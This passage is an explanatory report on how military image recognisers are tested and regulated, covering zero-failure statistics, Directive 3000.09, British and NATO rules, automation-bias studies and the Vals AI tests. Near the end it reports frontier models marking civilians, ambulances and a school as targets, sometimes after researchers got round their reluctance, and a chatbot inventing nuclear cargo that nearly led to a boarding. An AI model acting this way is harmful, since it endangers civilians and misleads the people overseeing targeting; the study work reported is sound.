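The zero-failure calculation assumes independent trials, and frames from a single approach aren't independent because they share the same runway, weather and lens. A two-minute approach recorded at 30 frames per second therefore can't demonstrate a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, even though it produces 3,600 frames and the calculation requires only 2,995.

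Statisticians estimate the number of independent images that would be equally informative as

n_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of frames, m is the number per approach, and ρ is the correlation between failures in frames from the same approach. With 100 approaches and a modest correlation of 0.1, 360,000 frames are worth only about 1,000 independent images. If every approach led to the same airport, even that would be too generous.

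Brat reports that in NASA's work on following painted lines with a camera, splitting neighbouring video frames between the training and test sets inflated the measured accuracy. His team divided the video into blocks, assigned each block to training or testing, and discarded the frames at the edges of the test blocks. This keeps near-copies of training frames out of the test set, but the two sets can still come from the same camera and place.

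He also objects, more basically, that the usual mathematical bounds on generalisation error assume that training, test and operational images come from the same distribution, which he does not expect for runway identification. An airport may repaint its markings or open a new runway, and snow may cover both, so even independent test images from last year's flights would not be a random sample of next year's.

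NASA responded by building a series of test sets, each less similar to the training images than the last, to find where accuracy begins to fall. A monitor could then reject images beyond that point. This is more informative than one average score, but it requires a measure of difference that rises with dangerous changes and is unaffected by harmless ones. Counting changed pixels might not work, because repainting the terminal could change more of them than removing a runway marking.

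There is still a good case that imperfect evidence can suffice for limited functions. Suppose that 100 airliners carry a runway detector that records its outputs without showing them to the pilots, while precise navigation data supply the correct positions. At five landings a day each, they would make 182,500 landings a year. If flights average two hours, the target of one major failure per 100,000 flight hours corresponds to one per 50,000 flights. About 150,000 landings without a failure would demonstrate that rate in ten months, if one could treat the landings as independent.

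The data wouldn't be fully independent, but they would include real dirt, glare and rain at many airports, and the developer could check each condition separately. If the operational design domain excludes snow, and a pilot who can see the runway makes the final decision, a remaining gap in the data is less likely to cause an accident. For a level C or D function, this seems a reasonable basis for approval.

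By the same calculation, a detector that lands the aircraft without a pilot would need about 1.5 billion landings, which would take the same fleet more than 8,000 years. Even this figure would be too low because of the lack of independence. Other systems would have to protect the aircraft when the detector fails.

Retraining changes a detector's weights, so a version retrained to fix a failure in heavy rain may make mistakes that the old one didn't. The developers can run the new version on recordings of all the earlier landings, but those recordings are no longer a fresh test once they have been used to find and fix the failure.

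## What accuracy and robustness do armed forces require?

No public rule of the United States, the United Kingdom or NATO appears to set a numerical accuracy requirement for software that recognises targets. The main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains no percentage, error rate or required number of test images. Developers must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected and reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". Civil aviation authorities, by contrast, publish maximum failure rates per flight hour.

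No numerical threshold for image recognition seems to be public, but unpublished ones may well exist. The directive makes the Pentagon's head of research responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and contracts for individual weapons often contain performance targets, some of them classified.

A single accuracy figure for all recognisers would also mean little, because the share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how rare the target is. A useful requirement would have to specify the measure, the mix of objects, the sensor and the weather as well as the percentage.

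### Advising an operator or selecting the target

The directive covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not cover unarmed drones, cyber tools, mines, manually guided munitions, or software that isn't part of a weapon system.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track, identify and prioritise possible targets, and steer the weapon in the final seconds.

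A "specific target group" can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. An operator who picks out the third Tu-95 on the apron has therefore selected a target, while one who orders a drone to attack any Tu-95 has left the selection to the recogniser. One network, with the same weights, could fall under four different sets of rules:

| Use of the recogniser | Status | Approval by senior officials |
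|---|---|---|
| Software sorts satellite images for analysts | Outside the directive | Not needed |
| An attack drone marks bombers on a screen, and the operator chooses one | Semi-autonomous weapon | Not needed |
| A gun at a staffed base picks out attacking drones while an operator supervises | Autonomous weapon, exempt from senior review | Not needed |
| A drone searches an airfield and attacks any Tu-95 it finds | Autonomous weapon | Needed before development and again before fielding |

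The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles call for testing every AI system within its defined uses, including the image-sorting software in the first row. But that software's errors can still lead to an attack. If it labels an airliner as a bomber and an analyst passes the label on, the mistake enters the target list before the directive applies. The directive's lighter treatment of advisory software makes sense only if the people using the software catch such errors.

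CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a wider definition, under which the directive would cover software that selects targets and commands weapons without further human intervention, even if the software runs on a server far from the drone. This would close part of the gap, but it is less clear whether it would cover software that only draws up a list for a person to approve.

### Testing against an enemy who adapts

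Developers must test both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those that senior officials do not review. Tests must show that a weapon works in "realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". To fool an aircraft recogniser, such an adversary might put tyres on aircraft wings, paint false outlines on the concrete, set out dummy bombers or print a pattern computed to mislead the software.

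The directive's definition of failure is broad enough to include all of these. Besides coding errors and malfunctions, it lists decoys, spoofing, other enemy countermeasures and unexpected situations on the battlefield. The armed services must also design AI to be "resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing". A high score on MAR20 would be poor evidence of such resilience because the dataset shows almost no covered aircraft.

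However, the directive doesn't list the attacks that testers must try, how strong they should be or how many images a test needs. Testers check that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", which the programme developing the weapon normally writes. If nobody wrote a requirement for snow, a recogniser could pass this check without processing a snowy image. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is supposed to judge more independently whether the weapons under that office's oversight have had rigorous tests in realistic conditions.

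The rules on changes after deployment suit image recognition better. Before a new autonomous weapon enters service, reviewers must verify that monitoring is in place to detect changes in its environment, input data and use. Such monitoring should flag a change of sensor or viewing angle, like the one in the 2021 Air Force test, before anyone relies on the output.

Developers must also show that they can quickly reprogram the software with new data, and then test any changes. These demands can conflict because retraining can take a single night, as it did for Project Maven in 2022, but the new version needs fresh tests. By the zero-failure calculation used in civil certification, it would have to identify 299 independent images without an error to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%. A team that wants to retrain overnight has to set aside a few hundred labelled images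 from the new place before it starts.

The directive asks for an acceptable level of risk that still allows the mission to succeed, rather than the lowest possible error rate. It notes that a weapon could achieve the lowest risk by never engaging any target. It doesn't state what level of risk is acceptable.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Three officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapons need a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists supports both reviews.

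At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within a set time and area, and accounts for the risk to people and objects that aren't targets. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they look at test results, operator training and evidence that engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so officials could reasonably disagree about whether adding one new bomber to the recogniser's target list is a substantial change.

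The following weapons don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases, crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks by engaging equipment, not people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some kinds of jammer.

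The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. All of these weapons still need testing and a legal review.

One practical reason to exempt defensive weapons is that nobody can approve every shot at dozens of incoming drones. But misidentifying an aircraft can be especially dangerous in air defence. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down near the Iraq-Kuwait border, killing both crew members. Patriot uses radar rather than camera images, but a camera-guided gun at an airbase could make the same kind of error.

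The directive bans no type of weapon, as Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led its 2023 update, told reporters (Breaking Defense, 2023). In June 2026, a Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive's text doesn't support that claim. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander could exercise when launching a drone that then picks its own targets.

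### The 2026 strategy and the overdue revision

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum calling for an "AI-first" fighting force. He also ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Liang reads this order as a sign that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier limits.

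In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine but didn't publish it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, Bloomberg reporters saw the document, which describes future systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it. It presents current practice as the reverse, with people starting the action. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own.

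On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. It also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security.

The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. A recogniser built for summer airfields would therefore have to keep working to some degree in snow, but the memorandum gives no number for the level required. The standard test methods might eventually provide one, although the agencies may classify those methods.

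The 90 days passed without a published revision. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report based on the Washington Post, noted that the new version was still not public at the end of September. There seem to be no reports of its release up to early December. The Pentagon could have finished it without announcing it, but the 2023 text is still the latest known public version.

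The American position in international talks is weak evidence of what the revised directive might contain, since a government can reject a duty in a treaty and still keep it in its own rules. At United Nations negotiations in Geneva in early September, the US and Russia pressed for changes to a draft agreement on autonomous weapons. According to Adevărul, negotiators removed a requirement that such weapons work predictably and another that a person check targets identified by AI before an attack.

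### What Congress might write into law

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee completed its draft of the annual defence policy bill, which would put much of the directive into law, including the review process, and add criteria for testing. Liang reports that the bill would require that operators can supervise a weapon and stop an attack, and that the military keeps records of the data and logic behind each target selection.

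The draft would also create an incident repository, a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be very useful for aircraft recognition, because few figures from real operations are public. However, calculating an error rate also requires a count of how often the system was used. Five misidentified aircraft in 50 uses is a 10% error rate, but in 5,000 uses it is 0.1%. The target selection records could provide that count if the Pentagon combined them with the repository.

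The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave it more freedom. In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine expected the policy bill and the defence budget to "get resolved at the same time", as Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports, and the budget was also in dispute.

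Even if the final bill omits the Senate's provisions, they may return in a later bill. They largely follow a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee after Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

The Senate text would require the operational test office to ensure that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Realistic tests need aircraft, decoys, cameras, flying time and people to label the results, so the cut would probably force the office to test fewer weapons or rely more on data from their developers.

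National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the same bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority. Hegseth is already planning a similar body. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that planners want this body to begin work by October 2027, and that Hegseth could delegate existing powers to it if Congress doesn't act. A specialist command might design better tests than a general office, but it would also have a reason to pass its own weapons, which makes the independent office more important.

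### British and NATO rules

The British Ministry of Defence published the first part of JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. JSP 936 is broader than the American directive because it applies to AI throughout the ministry, including software that only advises an analyst. Teams must assess the ethical risks of each project, and the riskiest proposals go to senior officials or ministers. Each part of the defence organisation must also have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI.

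JSP 936 puts into practice five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. The reliability principle requires systems to perform as expected within "acceptable performance parameters", which staff must test again when a system learns or moves to a new setting. The retesting rule describes the problem of distribution shift well, but each project decides what figure is "acceptable", as in the United States. British policy also rules out weapon attacks without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment".

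NATO set out principles of responsible use in its 2021 AI strategy, and the one on reliability closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 wording. NATO and the Pentagon both call for well-defined uses, and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. The Pentagon lists safety, security and effectiveness as the qualities to test, while NATO replaces effectiveness with robustness and adds that testing can include NATO or national certification. In 2023 a NATO review board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI. The principles themselves contain no test procedure or pass mark, and each member country decides how to apply them to its own weapons.

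All these rules limit testing mainly to the intended use, much as civil authorities certify a runway detector only within its operational design domain. An enemy has good reason to push a recogniser outside that range, so the American memorandum makes a useful addition by mentioning conditions beyond the intended ones, although it sets no numerical requirement for them.

### What the law of armed conflict requires

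The law of armed conflict doesn't set an accuracy figure either. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds the United Kingdom and most other countries, requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not one, and if in doubt, they must presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian. The United States has not joined the treaty, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on the situation, so a commander who has time may have to get an analyst to check the picture, while a crew under attack may not have to. Even perfect recognition of aircraft types would not always be enough to verify a target, because some types, such as the An-12, can carry either troops or civilian freight.

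The closest thing to an error rate comes from a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the United Nations war crimes tribunal. It concluded that if a force's precautions have worked in "a very high percentage of cases", a few failures don't necessarily make them inadequate. The committee gave no percentage, but a force needs a count of successes and failures to make this argument.

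### Does testing cost more lives than it saves?

Hegseth argues for faster approval because war is changing "faster than the process to support it", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. If soldiers are dying in drone attacks, a defence that spends another year in testing protects nobody during that year. CSIS similarly argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already gaining experience with autonomous drones in Ukraine.

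A memorandum on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed in September 2026 sets out procedures based on this view. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and officials can grant interim approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth issued the corrected copy in November.

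Commanders also know the circumstances of a particular target, which a general threshold cannot take into account. Mistaking a dummy for a Tu-95 at a remote bomber base wastes a missile, but at an airport shared with civilian aircraft, the same recogniser could mistake an airliner for a bomber and cause hundreds of deaths. A commander might sensibly accept a 10% error rate at the remote base but refuse even 0.1% at the shared airport.

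The opposing view is that a commander can't weigh an error rate that nobody has measured. A week after the June memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks to American troops, allies and others if the new directive shortened testing or reduced human judgment (Gallego, 2026). Horowitz is less worried about the revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. His trust in the military's motives is reasonable, but the 2021 Air Force program was far less accurate than its displayed confidence implied, and a commander who relied on that confidence in good faith would have misjudged the risk.

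An invented example shows how much testing the decision might need. Suppose that each month a camera-guided gun at a base would stop eight drone attacks, each of which would otherwise kill one person. Each month, 200 friendly aircraft also pass within range, each with one person aboard, and the gun shoots down any that it misidentifies. The gun saves more people than it kills if it misidentifies fewer than 8 of the 200 aircraft, an error rate below 4%.

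If the gun has correctly ignored 20 friendly aircraft in a row, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, which would mean 28 deaths a month. After 75 passes without an error, the upper limit falls just below the acceptable rate of 4%. A test team could fly 75 passes in a few days, so a short delay would allow enough testing. If each friendly aircraft carried ten people, the acceptable error rate would drop to 0.4% and the team would need about 750 passes. The passes would also have to cover the aircraft types, light and weather that the gun will meet.

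Both sides can accept much of this. The CSIS paper calls for the military to experiment in its own exercises, and to define and measure good performance before deployment. Hegseth's memorandum also makes interim approval depend on some test results. The harder cases arise when fighting has already begun and no suitable test images exist. A commander may then have good reason to use a recogniser whose accuracy hasn't been measured, but using it in combat won't automatically show how accurate it is. Video of a burning decoy can look much like video of a burning bomber, and both will count as successes unless someone checks the wreck.

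## Do human reviewers or general-purpose AI models catch the errors?

A person who checks a recogniser's output can remove most of its false alarms but can't add aircraft that the software never showed them. Reviewers sometimes abandon a correct answer because the software disagrees with them. Large AI models trained on text and images might provide a better second check. However, a widely reported test of such models in November 2026 measured which objects they would mark as targets, not how accurately they recognised those objects.

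### The US Army test described in 2021

In October 2021 Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led work on AI-assisted targeting at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, described a test in which software searched the data first and analysts then checked its findings, so analysts no longer had to search 700 square kilometres of imagery themselves. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that precision was 44% for the software alone, about 85% for people alone and more than 95% for the two together. The combined approach took about 60 minutes instead of more than 320.

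The published account doesn't give the number of images, the kinds of object, the number of analysts or the weather. It also doesn't explain whether the 95% is a precision. O'Callaghan called it a measure of "our capabilities to identify what to look for". The most important missing figure is recall, because a team can become faster and more precise while missing more targets. Here is an invented search for 100 aircraft that fits the three published percentages:

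| Who searches | Correct reports | False reports | Precision | Aircraft missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 70 | 89 | 44% | 30 |
| Analyst alone | 80 | 14 | 85% | 20 |
| Analyst checking the software's boxes | 68 | 3 | 96% | 32 |

The analyst in the last row rejects 86 of the 89 false alarms, which is excellent work, but also rejects two real aircraft and never looks at the 30 that the software missed. If the analyst checks only the boxes, the team's recall is

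recall of the team = recall of the software × share of correct boxes that the analyst keeps

or 0.70 × 68/70 = 68%, and it can never exceed the software's own 70%. The real test may have gone much better than this, but its published results can't rule it out.

A low score threshold makes sense in such a team because a person can reject a false box in seconds, but finding a missed aircraft means searching the area again. This may explain how software with 44% precision was useful. To estimate its recall, the team could also search a random sample of the areas without boxes. In the invented example, a 5% sample would contain only one or two of the 30 missed aircraft on average, so the team would need to combine samples from many searches.

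### Following wrong advice about aircraft

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead to errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the software gave no alert. An analyst who ignores the parts of an image where the software has drawn no boxes risks an error of omission.

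In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin used pictures of aircraft to test errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wingtips and the tail. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer. The results for the public came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

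Cadets changed their answer in 14% of the trials with advice, compared with 23% for the public, according to the summary table. The text gives rates about half as high, 6.5% and 11.6%, perhaps because they are based on a different count of trials. Cadets also gave more weight to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of trials when told it had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. For the public, the two rates were almost the same.

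In the easier rounds with AI advice, where all the features needed for the right answer were visible, members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of 1,592 trials. That total probably includes trials where the advice was correct. If half of the advice was wrong, as the study's design implies, people followed wrong advice about 18% of the time when they received it.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias, and suggest that military education may help. Skill at the task could also explain much of the difference. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than chance. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to stick with their first answer. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were more familiar.

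### When the reviewer has nothing to check against

People gave in far more often in two experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight grey pictures for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each one for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again:

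| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

A humanoid appearance made little difference to how often participants changed their answers. In the second experiment, they reversed 65.1% of their answers when a plain text box showed a conflicting answer from a machine, which is close to how a recogniser displays a label.

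Holbrook and colleagues write that the task does not resemble real military target identification. The picture on the screen gave no clue to the right answer, so participants could compare the robot's advice only with a hazy memory. In the aircraft study, people could look at the wings again. The contrast suggests that reviewers resist wrong advice better when they have evidence of their own, although the two studies also differ in many other ways.

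Having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the software's is a common recommendation, but it isn't enough by itself. Participants in both studies did this, and many still changed correct answers. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring time to deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only on request.

People can also make fatal errors by trusting a recognition system too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

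### Shared blind spots and time pressure

A second opinion helps most when the reviewer makes different mistakes from the software. If both look at the same overhead image, both are limited by what it shows. For example, the Boeing 777 and 787 look very alike from above, so a reviewer who doesn't know the image's scale may repeat the software's mistake. But an analyst would probably recognise a bomber covered in tyres, because a person can understand what the tyres are.

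People who work with software may also start to make the same kinds of mistakes it does. In experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its kind of error after they stopped receiving its help. An air force that trains new analysts on a recogniser's output could therefore weaken the human review it relies on to catch the recogniser's errors. Regular practice without the software would help to keep that review effective.

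Better software can also make reviewers less careful. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who rejects more than half of the boxes, as in the 2021 test, is constantly reminded to stay alert. With software that is right 99% of the time, an error might appear only once or twice in a shift.

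The time available for each check also matters. Checking the 159 boxes of the invented search in one hour leaves about 23 seconds for each. Ten times as many boxes would leave about two seconds, far less than participants had in the aircraft study. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that a model that does well on a fixed benchmark may behave differently when people must process thousands of outputs, so tests should cover the whole working arrangement, including the operators, the command structure and the pace of decisions.

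One reported failure involved text instead of images. According to Business Today, which relays a CNN report, an American intelligence analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo, and the answer falsely included components for nuclear weapons. The analyst did not check the answer and used AI again to turn it into a standard briefing. Commanders authorised an interception, and only a last-minute intervention stopped armed personnel from boarding the ship. The commanders were nominally reviewing the information, but the briefing's official format hid that nobody had verified it.

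### Would a general-purpose model do better?

Models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT can answer written questions about images. They typically convert patches of an image into lists of numbers, process these together with the words of the question, and produce an answer one piece of text at a time. They don't have to choose from a fixed list of types, so they could, in principle, describe an unfamiliar bomber as "a large swept-wing aircraft of unknown type". They might also recognise tyres, because they have learned from pictures of far more than aircraft.

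These are good reasons to test the models, but they don't show how well the models identify aircraft. Nearmap's *Why purpose-built AI outperforms generalist models for property intelligence* compares the company's own aerial-image detector with seven models from Anthropic and Google. Nearmap sells such a detector, so it has an interest in the result, and how well a model distinguishes features of houses is a poor guide to how well it distinguishes similar fighters. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that AI models can now help with military work that used to require experienced intelligence analysts or engineers. That is a broad claim about analysis and software, with no accuracy figure for identifying aircraft.

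The attacks on CLIP showed that training on huge datasets doesn't guarantee robustness either. One general-purpose model has helped with aircraft recognition in a more limited way, by writing descriptions used to train the October 2026 classifier tested on FGVC-Aircraft.

### The Vals tests of November 2026

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) examined whether such models would take part in targeting. Vals AI is a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models. It tested 14 models from eight companies in three settings:

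- **Drone pictures.** The models drew boxes around military targets in scenes of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, vehicles, civilians, medics and journalists. Most of the pictures were computer-generated.
- **A survey flight.** The models reported whether people were visible below a drone. After each positive report, they saw a picture of the same place after a strike.
- **Satellite pictures.** The models marked military objectives in real images of Minab in southern Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. Each model did this 32 times.

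NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* and Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report, give results for individual models. These are the rates for plain requests:

| Model | Company | Marked at least one target in drone pictures | Marked the school in satellite pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
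| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 79% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 78% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 71% | 69% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 6% | 0% |

The drone column also counts responses that marked only a tank, so it isn't an error rate. Vals AI says models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. In one scene, Opus 5.5 drew boxes around about 14 civilians. The published summaries don't give the share of boxes that were wrong, so readers can't calculate precision from them.

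The school column is closer to an error rate, but all the images show one place. For Opus 5.5's 22 out of 32, the Wilson interval runs from about 51% to 82%. It covers only repeated answers about these images, so it is weak evidence about other schools. OpenAI's zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Its three models marked the school in 9 to 13 of 32 runs once the researchers got round the models' reluctance, so the zero doesn't prove that they recognised it as a school.

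A change in willingness may also explain the difference between two generations of Claude. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of satellite responses, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5. The researchers link the rise to Anthropic's January 2026 revision of the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The increase does not show that visual accuracy fell.

According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, Anthropic told Bloomberg that the uses in the tests were "very clearly" against its rules and that today's most advanced systems aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic also said the study assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence in any real operation. OpenAI said it prohibits such uses and suspends accounts that break its policies. Both companies are preparing more safeguards.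 Google said its models aren't designed for these purposes. xAI and DeepSeek didn't reply.

Vals AI states that it did not set out to measure how accurately the models pick targets, whether their choices are lawful in war, or how well the models would perform in real American military operations. Its researchers had no access to the special versions of the models that governments use. The study is good evidence that these models can't be trusted to keep civilians off a target list, but it doesn't show whether they recognise objects better or worse than a specialised detector or a human analyst.

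Albeu adds that current general models are too slow to steer an attack drone but could label large amounts of video for training smaller networks. The smaller networks would learn any systematic mistakes in those labels, and the same general model could miss those mistakes when checking the networks' output.

### Seeing an object and judging its status

A model that draws a box around an ambulance may have mistaken it for an army truck, or may have recognised it and marked it anyway. Clearer images or better training pictures might correct the first error, but the second is about the ambulance's status and would remain even if the model recognised every object correctly. Testers could separate the two by asking the model what each object is before asking whether it is a military objective.

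In the survey flight, the models often correctly identified what was in view. Bloomberg reported that they continued to identify civilians as military targets, but according to Vals AI, they only had to report whether people were visible. DeepSeek's model described a scene with casualties in its reasoning text and then correctly reported a person. The models failed by continuing to supply reports that led to strikes.

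*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tests the second kind of error more directly. Language models act as commanders in a simulated conflict, and the scores include how often they choose civilian or dual-use targets. The distinction matters for aircraft types with both military and civilian users, such as the An-12.

Catching an error can depend on information outside the image. On 28 February 2026, a US missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Business Today, citing Bloomberg, reports that an analyst had recorded years earlier that the former naval facility was now a school, but in a tool not linked to the main target database. Planners continued to rely on outdated imagery. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a similar account from the Los Angeles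 Times.

Accounts differ on AI's role in the strike. OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) blames an AI system, reportedly Claude, but the summary is AI-generated and carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. Albeu cites a Bloomberg report that outdated data and over-reliance on the Maven targeting system both contributed. Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) holds the Pentagon responsible. The Pentagon has declined to comment during its investigation. None of this establishes that a classifier mistook the school for a military building.

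The Vals test is also inconclusive, because it used images from 2024 and 2025, one of which shows children in a playground. If the planners' images were older and showed a naval facility, a recogniser could have described them correctly and still been wrong about the building's current use. A reviewer with the same images would have needed a newer picture or the analyst's note to notice the error.
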